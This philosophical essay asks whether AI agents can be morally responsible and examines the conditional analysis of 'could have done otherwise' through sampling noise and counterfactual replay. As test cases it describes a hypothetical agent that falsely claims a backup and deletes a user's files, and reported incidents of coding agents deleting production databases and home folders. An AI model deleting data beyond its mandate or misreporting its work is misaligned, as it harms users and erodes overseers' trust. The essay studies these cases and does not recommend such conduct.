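# Whether conditional ability to do otherwise grounds moral responsibility in AI agents

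## What the question asks and the ideas it uses

An agent is morally responsible for an act when it is open to praise or blame for that act. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether people can be responsible if the past and the laws of nature leave them only one course of action, and the dispute has often centered on whether a person could have done otherwise. The same question arises for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task by choosing and carrying out steps such as reading files, running commands or sending messages. They are now usually built on a large language model, a program trained to continue text. A known procedure calculates each step, which may seem to imply that the agent could never have acted differently and that blaming or thanking it therefore makes no sense.

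Two imaginary cases illustrate the question. In the deleted archive, a user asks an agent to tidy her disk. The agent falsely tells her that it has backed up her old files, then deletes them without asking. She resents the agent. In the stopped payment, an agent that handles a user's bills holds back a payment to a fraudster, though nobody had told it to look out for fraud. This saves the user money, and she is grateful to the agent. Both reactions are easy to understand, but it is much harder to say whether either is fitting, in the sense of representing the agent as it really is.

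The deleted archive resembles real incidents. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how, on 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the software company PocketOS's production database and its backups in a single call to the company's cloud provider. According to Notebookcheck, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch and went ahead rather than stopping to ask. Afterwards it produced a confession that it had broken every safety rule it had. A confession invites people to respond to the agent as a wrongdoer, but other incidents invite excuses. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of why OpenAI's coding tool Codex had deleted some users' files: the model had tried to redefine a system setting to create a temporary folder, and by "an honest mistake"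 had deleted the user's home folder instead. People use that phrase for a colleague they do not want blamed. The same excuse is harder to offer for the deleted archive because of the false assurance about the backup.

### How an AI agent comes to act

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. Keshet (2026) outlines the basic stage of training in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in huge quantities of human writing, while an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Developers of agents usually add reinforcement learning, which Keshet's outline omits. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. After training,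 the weights stay unchanged while the model runs.

When the agent is at work, its context goes in. The context is everything the model has in front of it at a given step: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the results of earlier steps. From the context and the weights the model computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ that could come next, and then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

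$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature setting, $T$, makes the probabilities more even or more lopsided. A sampling rule picks one token, the program adds it to the context, and the calculation starts over. When the tokens spell out a command, ordinary software around the model runs it and adds the result to the context.

A real deletion takes many tokens, often after text in which the model works out what to do, but the example can be simplified to a single choice. Suppose that at the decisive step in the deleted archive story, the agent has a probability of 0.7 of deleting the files and 0.3 of asking the user first. The 0.7 covers every wording of the deletion command, and the 0.3 covers every wording of the question. To choose, the program draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.7, the agent deletes the files; otherwise, it asks. These random numbers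 are the sampling noise, and in most systems they come from a routine that only imitates chance. In the story, the number was below 0.7, so the agent deleted the files.

These odds hold for one set of weights, one context and one temperature, say $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$, the same scores would give deletion a probability of about 0.84. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable option, the agent would delete every time, with essentially no noise left. People can also change what the agent does without changing its weights. Fortune (2026) explains that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has settings that let a user forbid certain actions unless she gives permission, though some programmers prefer to let the agent go ahead because it saves time. With such a setting in place, the agent would have had to ask the user before deleting the archive.

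Keshet thinks that picking between options with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 is not a choice. On this view, the output varies from run to run because the system selects at random from a distribution the model has learned, without weighing the alternatives or committing itself to one. A coin toss also has two possible results, but nobody thinks the coin decides between them. "Choice" is a convenient word for the step, but using it doesn't settle whether the system chooses.

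### Responsibility, resentment and fit

The agent caused the loss of the files, but a failing disk could have caused the same loss, so moral responsibility has to involve more than causing harm. As a first approximation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes judging a person responsible as attributing certain powers and capacities to her and seeing her behaviour as arising in the right way from her having and exercising them. Philosophers disagree about which powers those are. In *Can Machines Be Morally Responsible?*, Williams (2022) identifies two that philosophers often require, control over one's actions and the ability to recognise reasons, and thinks it possible that some future AI system will have both.

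Compensation is a separate matter. Williams considers responding to harm done by a system that does not meet the conditions of responsibility with a liability fund attached to the system, a burden on those who rely on it, or a burden on its creators. Any of these might be sensible policy in the deleted archive case, and none requires the agent to be open to blame. Even if it were, its developers and its user might still share the responsibility.

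Blame often takes the form of an emotion. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, uses the name "reactive attitudes" for responses such as resentment and gratitude, which depend on what we believe about other people's attitudes and intentions towards us. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, describes them as responses to the quality of will, whether good, ill or indifferent, that people show each other and themselves. In Strawson's example, a person whose hand is stepped on may feel the same pain whether it was an accident by someone trying to help or an act of contemptuous disregard, but only the contempt calls for much resentment. Similarly, a person who benefits from someone else's action has reason for gratitude only if the other person meant to benefit her out of goodwill, and not if the benefit was a side effect of another plan.

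The user who lost her archive would have lost the same files if the disk had failed. But in resenting the agent, she also thinks that it treated her with disregard and has to answer for it. Similarly, the stopped payment kept the money safe whatever the agent's reason for acting, but in feeling grateful, the user also thinks that the agent acted for her sake.

Because these attitudes contain such thoughts, they can be right or wrong about their objects, much as fear can be right or wrong about danger. An attitude is fitting when it represents its object correctly, but a fitting attitude may still be a bad one to have. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review of a book by Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, mentions that there may be reasons of fit to be amused by a racist joke and moral reasons not to be. Yao's *The good fit* challenges a sharp separation between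 the accuracy of an emotion and its moral assessment. We can address the question about AI agents without settling that dispute, using only the simpler distinction between whether an attitude is accurate and whether feeling or showing it does any good.

Whether resentment is fitting and whether it is useful to feel or show it are questions that can easily have different answers. An angry message goes into the agent's context and may make it more cautious for the rest of the session. If the developers use complaints in later training, the next version may ask before it deletes. These are decent reasons to show anger, or even to fake it, and they would be equally good if the agent had no will towards its user at all. Resentment can also be entirely fitting but not useful, as when a person has been wronged by a colleague and dwelling on it only does harm.

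Strawson saw the same gap in older debates. Some philosophers had defended blame and punishment by pointing to their success in regulating behaviour, and he had an imagined opponent reply that this "is not even the right sort of basis" for those practices as we understand them. The two questions are even easier to confuse with AI agents, because developers can use praise and complaints directly in training, with real and sometimes measurable benefits. Those benefits don't show whether the agent wronged the user who lost her files, though the people who built or sold it may have.

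### The argument that resentment never fits

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Incompatibilists hold that free will or moral responsibility cannot exist if determinism is true, and compatibilists deny this. The suspicion that AI agents cannot be blameworthy draws on incompatibilism, and the argument for it has four steps.

(1) Resentment fits only an agent that is responsible for the act.

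(2) An agent is responsible for an act only if it could have done otherwise.

(3) Training and inputs fix what an AI agent does.

(4) So an AI agent could not have done otherwise, and resentment towards it does not fit.

Put "gratitude" for "resentment" and the same steps tell against the user's thanks in the stopped payment.

Step (1) follows from what resentment is. If resenting a party involves representing it as answerable for an act, then resenting a party that is not answerable misrepresents it. The step is close to a truism for anyone who thinks that holding a person responsible consists in attitudes like resentment, a view often drawn from Strawson.

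Step (2) is the principle of alternative possibilities. Everyday practice supports it, because "she had no choice" is among the most common excuses. It also fits how deciding feels to the person doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) compares the future, on this picture of free will, to a garden of forking paths that branch off from a single past. If determinism is true, only one path is open. The entry uses this to set out what it calls the Classical Incompatibilist Argument, which says that anyone who acts freely could have done otherwise, that nobody can do otherwise if determinism is true, and that nobody therefore acts freely if it is.

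*Taking the Straight Path. P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility* (De Mesel, 2022) quotes a version of the argument that Strawson later stated in terms of the reactive attitudes. On this version, ordinary moral thinking treats these attitudes as appropriate only if the agent could have acted otherwise. If determinism is true, no agent ever could have, so the attitudes are never appropriate. Strawson did not accept the conclusion. He thought that "He could have helped" rules out certain kinds of obstacles, such as a lack of strength or money, but does not deny that something caused the man not to help. If someone replies that helping was not in the man's nature, we tend to think worse of the man.

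The AI version differs from these in step (3), which is a claim about one engineered system rather than the whole universe. Nobody has established that determinism is true of the universe, so a defender of human responsibility can always hope that it is false. But if the agent had deleted the archive under greedy decoding, an engineer could restore the weights and the context, run the agent again and, barring small hardware irregularities, see it delete the files again. With sampling, the weights and the context fix only the odds, 0.7 to 0.3, so (3) is true only if the random number drawn counts as one of the inputs.

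The inference to (4) also assumes that an agent cannot do otherwise than what its training and inputs fix. Whether this holds depends on what "could have done otherwise" means. According to the conditional analysis, an agent could have done otherwise if and only if it would have done otherwise had it chosen, wanted or tried to. On the unconditional reading, it could have done otherwise only if it might have done so with the same past and the same laws. The argument has to use the same meaning from (2) to (4). The conditional analysis makes the requirement in (2) modest, but then (4) does not obviously follow. On the unconditional reading, (4) follows much more readily, but (2) then needs a reason why responsibility should require something so strong.

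The main views disagree about these steps. Compatibilists who accept the conditional analysis accept (2) and (3) but deny that (4) follows, because it may be true that the agent would have asked first if it had chosen to. Incompatibilists read (2) unconditionally and accept the inference from (3) to (4), so they can dispute only (3). List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, accepts that responsibility requires free will and that free will requires alternatives, but rejects the inference to (4). List argues that the relevant possibilities are those left open by an agent's beliefs, goals and options, regardless of what its underlying algorithm determines. Philosophers who follow Harry Frankfurt reject (2). Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible without being able to do otherwise. Sceptics about free will accept the conclusion and extend it to human beings.

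List cites a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60 per cent described themselves as compatibilists. The figure concerns free will in general, not machines. It gives reason to distrust the argument as a whole, but it doesn't show which step fails, because compatibilists disagree about that.

If the argument in steps (1) to (4) does have the fault, it fails to show that resentment is unfitting. That wouldn't show that resentment is fitting, because being able to do otherwise is at most one of the things responsibility requires. List says that great apes probably have free will in his sense but largely lack the capacity for moral thought, and he holds that an AI system would need that capacity too before it could bear responsibility. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides the literature on whether AI systems can be moral agents into two camps. The accommodating camp holds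 that a sufficiently complex functional organisation could supply what moral agency requires, while the sceptical camp holds that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentionality or the ability to act for reasons. Steps (1) to (4) don't settle which camp is right.

Keshet is a sceptic who reaches the argument's conclusion without using (2) or (3). Keshet holds that responsibility requires states that mean something to the system itself and the capacity to take an act as one's own. Keshet thinks language models have neither, and would be no closer to responsibility if their outputs were undetermined. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another incompatibilist argument, that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its acts. An agent might fail that test however many alternatives it had. Resentment also depends on the attitude an act expresses. Even if the agent in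 the deleted-archive example could have asked first, in whatever sense responsibility requires, the user's resentment would be mistaken if the deletion expressed no disregard for her.

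## The conditional analysis applied to AI agents

On the conditional analysis, the agent that deleted the archive could have asked the user first as long as it would have asked had it chosen to, even if training, inputs and noise determined the deletion. Philosophers developed this analysis for human beings, and the case for it is strongest for them. Applying it to an AI agent also requires explaining what it would be for the agent to choose differently.

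### The case for the analysis

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a man is free when he finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this contrasts freedom with compulsion, not with causation. A person is compelled when something outside her forces her to act against her will. If one woman stays at home because she is tired and another because someone has locked her in, both have causes for staying, but only the second is unfree.

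Hobbes's definition covers what a person does but not what she might have done instead, so incompatibilists can object that a person who does just what she wants may still have had no alternative. In a 1748 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities*, David Hume included alternatives by defining liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". On this definition, we may stay still or move, whichever we choose. Hume thought that everyone except prisoners in chains has this "hypothetical liberty".

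G. E. Moore argued from ordinary speech in *Ethics* (1912). A man who spent the morning in his chair could have walked a mile in twenty minutes, but he could not have run two miles in five. There is an obvious difference between the walk and the run, even if determinism is true and earlier causes determined that he would do neither. Moore's explanation is that the man would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, but could not have completed the run whatever he chose. Moore was less certain that free will requires nothing further.

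A. J. Ayer, who defended a similar view in 1954, thought the opposite of freedom is constraint. A man with a pistol at his head lacks the freedom to refuse because of the pistol, not simply because his act has a cause. Ayer also counted some inner conditions as constraints. A kleptomaniac may resolve not to steal and then steal anyway, so his resolutions make no difference to what he does.

The shared idea can be written as a formula for an agent $S$ and an act $A$:

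$$S \text{ can do } A \iff (S \text{ tries to do } A \;\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\;\; S \text{ does } A)$$

The boxed arrow means "if the first thing were so, the second would be so". On Robert Stalnaker's account, we imagine a situation in which $S$ tries to do $A$ and everything else is as similar as possible to how things actually were. The conditional is true if $S$ does $A$ in that situation. Some versions use "chose" or "wanted" instead of "tried". The right-hand side contains no word for ability, so the formula explains ability without circularity.

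The conditional analysis distinguishes an agent that was unwilling to act otherwise from one that was prevented. Suppose two agents each delete a user's archive without asking first. One has a working tool for messaging the user and doesn't use it. The other's tool is broken, so its messages never reach the user. The first agent could have asked, because it would have asked if it had tried to, but the second could not have. Both agents might run on the same weights, so the difference depends on whether an attempt to ask would have succeeded, not on whether training fixed what the agent tried to do.

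A complaint about the deletion concerns the agent's specific ability, meaning what it could do at that step, rather than its general ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with a trained tennis player. She still has the general ability to serve when she is miles from a court without a racquet, but she has the specific ability only when she is at the service line with a racquet and ball. The agent with the broken tool likewise keeps its general ability to ask users questions. The conditional analysis is most naturally read as an account of specific ability.

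An agent can have this conditional ability even if its past is fixed, because determinism leaves open what would have followed from a different past. If a lift is on the ground floor because nobody pressed a button, it is still true that it would have gone up if somebody had pressed 5, even if the causes of nobody's pressing 5 go back a thousand years. Similarly, if an engineer restores the agent's weights, context and noise a hundred times and watches it delete the files each time, the agent makes the same choice in every run, so the runs don't show whether it would have asked if it had chosen to.

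The conditional analysis requires a fair amount of regularity. Hume pointed out that nobody could mean by liberty that our actions have little connection with our motives. If later random noise could make an agent delete the files even after it had chosen to ask, it would be doubtful whether the agent would have asked had it chosen to. Noise between the choice and the act therefore reduces this kind of ability, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI agents freer by making them more random.

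The obvious objection is that a determined agent could not have had different wants, so it matters little what she would have done with them. Classical compatibilists answered that the conditional still marks the boundary of her control. Some acts were available to her if she wanted them, and others were out of reach whatever she wanted. Critics' best counterexamples involve people who could not have formed the other want at all. But the boundary is real, and we use it whenever we accept "I couldn't get through to you" as an excuse and reject "I didn't feel like calling".

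### Floridi and Sanders on artificial agents

Floridi and Sanders (2004) applied the conditional analysis to machines well before large language models. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they wrote that artificial agents "could have acted differently had they chosen differently". In the rest of the sentence, which List quotes, they add that these agents could also have chosen differently, because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive.

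Floridi and Sanders define three of these words. An interactive system changes its state in response to a stimulus. An autonomous system can also change its state without one. An adaptive system can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system has these properties depends on the level of abstraction, their term for the set of features that someone has chosen to observe.

Whether an agent built on a language model counts as adaptive depends on the level at which it is observed. Its user sees it respond to her messages, continue a long task without new ones, and handle folders more carefully in the afternoon because she complained in the morning. At that level it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. An engineer who observes the weights and the context sees that the weights stay the same all day. At this level the agent's rules have not changed, and it takes more care in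 the afternoon because it applies the same fixed procedure to a context that now includes the complaint.

Floridi and Sanders can accept both descriptions, because by a moral agent they mean only something that can perform actions for good or evil. They hold that it need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. On their view, the agent that deleted the archive could be the source of a bad act without being open to blame. Anyone who uses their remark about acting differently to justify the user's resentment is going further than they did.

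The remark also leaves its most important term, choosing, unexplained. We know roughly what it involves for a person to choose differently. For a language model, it could mean at least three things: receiving a different input, having a different goal-like state inside it, or writing a different plan before acting. Each gives the conditional a different "if" part, or antecedent, and the conditional can be true with one antecedent and false with another.

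### A different input

If the user had written, "Check with me before you delete anything," the agent would probably have asked her first. This is the easiest conditional to test, since anyone can edit the message and run the agent again.

But the test is too easy to pass. A thermostat that switched the heating on would have left it off if the room had been warmer, yet nobody concludes that it could have done otherwise in any sense that bears on blame. If "had it chosen" meant only that a system reliably responds to different inputs, nearly every device with a sensor or a button would have the ability that responsibility is supposed to require.

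The classical analysis was about the agent's will, but changing the input changes the agent's situation. Moore's man could have gone for a walk on the same morning he spent in his chair, with nothing different except his choice. If we say only that he would have gone had his doctor ordered a walk, we learn that he listens to his doctor. That may be worth knowing, and tests of whether an agent responds to moral reasons do vary its inputs, but it isn't what Moore meant.

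A change in input can also alter what a language model does for reasons unconnected with anything like a choice. Renaming a folder might shift the model's output probabilities slightly, and sometimes that would be enough to make the agent ask a question instead of deleting files. It would be odd to say that the agent chose differently in such a case.

### A different goal inside the agent

A goal-like state, meaning one that steers what the agent does across many situations, comes closer to what Hume meant by the will. An example would be a tendency to put free disk space ahead of the user's files. The conditional is then that the agent would have asked if that state had been different and everything else, including the user's message, had stayed the same.

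List gives a test for when a state of this kind makes the difference to an act. The agent would not perform the act without the state, and with the state it would also perform the act in other similar circumstances. In List's example, an intention to vote yes makes the difference to a committee member's raised arm, because the arm would stay down without the intention and, with it, would go up even in slightly different circumstances. In the deleted archive, a tendency to favour free space would pass if the agent asks without it, and with it deletes even when the folders have other names or the user phrases her request another way. The second condition excludes flukes such as the renamed folder.

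The thermostat is still a problem, because the setting of its dial can pass for a goal. If the dial were set lower, the heating would stay off, in this room and in others like it. List doesn't treat the thermostat as a chooser because we can explain everything it does just as well without mentioning goals. So a conditional about an agent's goals improves on one about its inputs only if the state inside the agent really is a goal, and we can't determine that from the conditional itself.

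Where the change is made also matters. An agent's tendencies come partly from its weights, partly from the temporary values the network computes as it processes the context, and partly from instructions, such as a developer's line telling it to keep disks tidy. Retraining the weights is the most drastic change. "It would have asked if it had been trained differently" resembles "she would have helped if she had been brought up differently", which few people would accept as showing that she could have helped. A smaller, shorter-lived change to those temporary values is a better stand-in for a different choice because it leaves more of the agent as it was.

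### A different plan written before acting

Many agents write out what they are going to do before they do it. Suppose the agent had written, just before the deletion, "I'll remove the old folders now to free up space." An engineer can replace this with "I'll check with the user before removing anything" and let the agent continue from there, keeping the user's request, the weights and the earlier steps the same.

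An agent's written plan resembles a human intention in some ways, and a thermostat has nothing like it. The plan comes before the act, mentions the act, and goes into the context from which the agent computes its next steps. The plan is also readable, so nobody has to search the network to find out what to change.

If the antecedent is the agent's written plan, the analysis has a weakness, because the plan may have no effect. If an engineer changes the plan and the agent deletes the files anyway, the plan did not determine the action. The agent is then like Ayer's kleptomaniac, who steals regardless of what he has resolved to do, and the conditional is false. It might still be true with a goal as the antecedent, if some state in the network led to both the written plan and the deletion.

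Some sentences the agent writes are factual claims rather than plans. In the case of the deleted archive, the agent had already told the user, falsely, that her files were backed up, and that claim was in its context when it reached the deletion. If an engineer changed the claim to "No backup exists yet" and the agent then asked before deleting, the change would be closer to correcting a false belief than to making a different choice. If the agent would have held back without its false report, the deletion looks more like a mistake, and the user's complaint should perhaps be about how the false report came about.

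### Replaying the deletion with the same noise

When an engineer changes the plan and runs the agent again, the new run also draws new noise. If the agent now asks first, the cause might be the new plan or it might be chance, since the agent would have asked first in three runs out of ten with the old plan.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) describes this as the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An intervention changes something and shows what tends to happen in fresh runs, while a counterfactual concerns what would have happened on one past occasion. The user wants to know about the occasion on which she lost her files, but with fresh noise an engineer could tell her at most that the agent would probably have asked.

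Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe a model that is asked for its favourite colour, answers blue, and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. They then consider what it would have added if it had answered purple. If the model samples afresh after the word is changed, it thanks the user and asks for her favourite. If it reuses the original noise, it adds that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the first reply and changes only what depends on the colour. Restarting the random number generator from the same seed would not reproduce the same noise for each word, because the edited text already contains part of the answer and the draws would no longer line up.

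Both groups use the Gumbel-max method. For each token $i$ that could come next, the program draws a separate noise term $U_i$ from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after Emil Gumbel. It adds the noise to the natural logarithm of the token's probability $p_i$ and picks the token with the largest sum:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \,(\ln p_i + U_i)$$

This method picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it, so nobody could tell from the output that the program was using it. Its advantage is that it keeps the noise separate from the probabilities. An engineer can save the noise, change the input, the network or the text written so far, let the model compute new probabilities, and add the old noise to them. To save space, Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step and recreate the noise when they need it.

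Suppose the agent in the deleted archive example worked this way, and the noise at the decisive step was 0.2 for deleting and 0.5 for asking. The table shows the result with the original probabilities and with two altered pairs.

| Probability of deleting / asking | Sum for deleting | Sum for asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 (what happened) | −0.357 + 0.2 = −0.157 | −1.204 + 0.5 = −0.704 | deletes |
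| 0.6 / 0.4 | −0.511 + 0.2 = −0.311 | −0.916 + 0.5 = −0.416 | deletes |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | −2.303 + 0.2 = −2.103 | −0.105 + 0.5 = 0.395 | asks |

With this noise, the agent deletes the files whenever the probability of deleting is above about 0.574, and asks whenever it is below.

The shift to 0.6 and 0.4 could result from a slightly different input, such as an extra line in which the user mentions that she still opens some of the old files. The shift to 0.1 and 0.9 is large enough to result from a different plan, with "I'll check with the user" in place of "I'll remove the old folders", or from an altered goal inside the network that puts keeping her files ahead of freeing space. But a blunt instruction to ask first might produce the same numbers. The calculation uses only the probabilities and the noise, so we can't use it to tell which kind of change produced them. For that, we need to know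 what the engineer altered.

In the middle row, the agent still deletes the files, but this does not show that it could not have asked. The conditional is about what happens when the agent has chosen to ask. At 0.6 to 0.4 it still leans towards deleting, and nobody would say that it had chosen to ask.

If nobody saved the noise, an exact replay is impossible, but we can still recover part of the answer, because the deletion rules out every combination of noise that would have led the agent to ask. Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise from the remaining combinations and use it to generate counterfactuals. In our example, of the runs in which the agent deletes the files when the probability of deletion is 0.7, one in seven would still end in deletion if that probability were 0.1 (0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 0.14). So on the occasion when the user lost her files, the agent would have asked with a probability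 of about 0.86 had it been in the altered state. This is slightly lower than the 0.9 for fresh runs because the deletion is some evidence that the noise favoured deletion.

### Why the sampling method matters

Sampling methods with the same odds can still differ in what would have happened had the odds been different. This can occur with three options but need not with two. In the two-option case, drawing one number and comparing it with the probability of deletion also means that one in seven of the runs that delete at 0.7 would still delete at 0.1.

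Suppose the agent can ask, delete or stop work, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The program lays these out in that order along a line from 0 to 1 and draws 0.75, which falls in the stretch for deleting. If some change made the probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the same draw would fall in the stretch for stopping. Under this method, the agent would have stopped even though deleting has become more likely and no other option has become more likely relative to it.

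The Gumbel-max method never gives that result because it has a property called counterfactual stability, meaning a replay switches from the original option to another only if the other has become more likely relative to the original. In the example, deleting and stopping each became 1.5 times as likely and asking became less likely, so the agent would still have deleted the files. Systems commonly choose only among the most probable tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues point out that the property is not guaranteed when they do.

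Stability makes counterfactuals more natural, but it doesn't make them true of every agent. Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel method partly by precedent, since psychologists have modelled human choices in a similar way since the 1920s. That is a good reason to build a sampler this way. If an agent's sampler works differently, however, what the agent would have done on a given occasion depends on that sampler, so its engineers should replay that one.

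Defenders of the conditional analysis can apply it more precisely to AI agents than to humans, for whom they can only estimate what a person would have done if she had chosen otherwise. If an AI agent's weights, context and noise were saved, an engineer can compute the answer. This is possible because those inputs fixed the original run.

### What happens when researchers change the antecedent

Experiments show that it is hard to change one thing inside a language model without changing others. Ravfogel and colleagues altered GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b using established techniques that push the network's internal values in a chosen direction, edit a stored fact, or retrain the model to follow instructions. They then compared the original text with what the altered model would have written with the same sampling noise. Even narrow changes had side effects. For instance, changes aimed at how a model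 handles gender also altered passages unrelated to gender.

The same difficulty would affect a test of the deleted archive case, although a model's handling of gender is not a goal. Under the analysis, we imagine a different choice with everything else as similar as possible. If an engineer alters what looks like the agent's concern for the user's files and the agent then asks before deleting, it may have become more careful, hesitant about everything, or worse at writing commands. To tell these apart, the engineer would have to check that the altered agent still deletes files when the user has clearly approved it and still does the rest of its work as before.

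A more recent experiment changed something that works like a goal, but did so through the model's instructions, and so from outside it. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) wanted to show students improved versions of their own writing. They used 4,689 summaries by school pupils and 2,279 essays by university students learning English, all scored by experts, and trained a language model to write to a given score on a given criterion. For each student's text, they worked out noise that would have led the model to produce it, then replayed that noise with a different score in the instructions.

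The outputs moved towards the new target, though far from perfectly. Agreement between the requested score and an automated marker's score was 0.668 for the summaries and 0.404 for the essays, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 is complete agreement. The best of three other methods reached 0.327 and 0.325, respectively. The similarity between the new text and the student's own was 0.391 for the summaries and 0.477 for the essays, on a scale from 0 to 1. One rival method stayed closer to the students' summaries, at 0.498, but its agreement with the requested score was only 0.103.

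The score in the instructions set the model's aim, and its text depended on that aim. But the aim was part of the input, so the experiment changed the input and the goal together, and the thermostat example is a reason not to read too much into the effect of the input. The researchers had also trained the model specifically to respond to such instructions. The figures do show that a model can have an aim without achieving it. When a model's aim changes and its output does not change accordingly, the conditional is false for that output, just as it was false for Moore's man and the two-mile run.

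In the case of the deleted archive, the most convincing evidence would come from changing a goal inside the network, keeping the user's message and the noise the same, and finding that the agent asks before deleting but is otherwise unchanged. A compatibilist who accepts the conditional analysis would then have good reason to reject step (4) of the argument against resentment, because the agent could have done otherwise in the same sense that she thinks people can. Keshet, who denies that picking from a distribution is a choice, could accept all the experiment's results and reply that the engineer had only changed a setting.

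## Counterexamples to the conditional analysis and attempts to repair it

If an engineer changes only an agent's goal and the agent then asks before deleting, the conditional analysis implies that the original agent could have asked. This conclusion depends on the analysis, which Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, call "almost uncontroversially false". The conditional can be true of someone who lacks an ability and false of someone who has it. Both problems also arise for AI agents.

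### Agents that cannot form the other goal

Roderick Chisholm objected in 1964 that a man might be unable to choose otherwise even though he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. Such a man could not have done otherwise, so "he could have done otherwise" must mean more than the conditional. Keith Lehrer gave an example in 1968, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Someone offers a man a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he does not choose to, and as things stand he is unable to touch one.

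In a familiar variation, a childhood trauma has left Danielle unable to want to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, but she could not have wanted to. Ayer's way of dealing with the kleptomaniac doesn't help here, because Danielle does what she wants.

For an AI counterpart, suppose developers have rewarded an agent so heavily for finishing tasks without interruptions that no context leads it to form the goal of asking first. Call this the no-questions agent. If the user writes that her files are irreplaceable, or orders it to check with her, it still plans to delete them. But if an engineer installs the goal of asking by changing numerical values inside the network, the agent asks a clear question and waits for the answer. It passes the engineer's test,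 so the conditional analysis implies that it could have asked, even though no message from anyone would have led it to ask.

A defender of the analysis might reply with Strawson's point that we think worse of a man if helping was not in his nature. The no-questions agent may seem more like this man than like Danielle, whose phobia has nothing to do with how much she cares about anyone. But this reply supports blaming the agent without showing that it could have done otherwise. If the callous man is blameworthy even though he could not have helped, then responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise, and step (2) of the argument against resentment is false. The conditional analysis was supposed to answer the argument while keeping that step.

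Schlosser discusses another of Lehrer's examples in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*. A demonic being has secretly implanted a device in a man's brain that paralyses him if he doesn't choose to act. He would act if he chose to, but since he doesn't choose to, he can't. Something similar could happen to an AI agent if a supervising program withdrew its messaging tool whenever its written plan contained no question. By the time this agent deletes the files, it has no way to ask, although it would have kept the tool if it had planned to use it. Whether the agent could have asked depends on the time considered. It could perhaps have asked when it began to plan, but it then lost the tool because of its own plan.

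### Adding that the agent could have chosen

The obvious repair is to require also that the agent could have chosen to ask. But "could have chosen" is another claim about ability, and a defender of the analysis has only one way to explain such claims:

$$S \text{ can choose } A \iff (S \text{ chooses to choose } A \;\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\;\; S \text{ chooses } A)$$

We then have to ask whether $S$ could have chosen to choose $A$, and the same formula applies again, without end. People hardly ever choose to choose anything, so their freedom probably does not depend on an infinite series of such choices.

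With an AI agent, the series ends with things the agent did not choose. The agent may plan to ask because it wrote, a moment earlier, that it should consider whether to ask. We can then question whether it could have written that line, and do the same for each earlier line until we reach the first. Before the first line there are only the weights and a context that other people supplied.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two attempts to avoid the regress while keeping the conditional. One is Donald Davidson's proposal that the "if" part should not mention an act. He suggests that a person can do something intentionally if she would do it given desires and beliefs that made it reasonable. Having a desire isn't an act, so the question of whether she could perform it doesn't arise. But Lehrer's man still satisfies the condition, because he would eat a red sweet if he desired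 one, even though he cannot have that desire. The no-questions agent satisfies it too, because it would ask if it had the goal.

Christopher Peacocke keeps the original conditional and adds that the possibility of the agent's trying must be close, meaning roughly that we could not reasonably rely on its not happening. For example, the possibility of toxic fumes getting into a railway carriage is distant if the carriage has intact insulation, but close if some luggage merely happens to be blocking the gap. This requirement gives the right answer for the no-questions agent, since we can rely on its never trying to ask, but it fails when the inability is temporary. An example in the encyclopedia is someone whose aversion to red sweets is an unpredictable mood. She might easily have been in a different mood, so the possibility of her trying is close, but while the mood lasts she is as unable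 to take a red sweet as Lehrer's man.

An agent can get into such a state by chance. Early in a session, an unlikely random draw might lead it to write "This user hates interruptions", and with that sentence in its context it might never form the goal of asking. A slightly different draw would have avoided this, so the possibility that it tries to ask is close. But once the sentence is there, the agent is as unable to ask as the no-questions agent.

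### Trying and failing

In J. L. Austin's 1956 example, by contrast, the conditional is false but the agent still seems to have the ability. A good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried to hole it and didn't, so it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried. Yet she has the skill and holes most putts like it, so we want to say that she could have holed this one.

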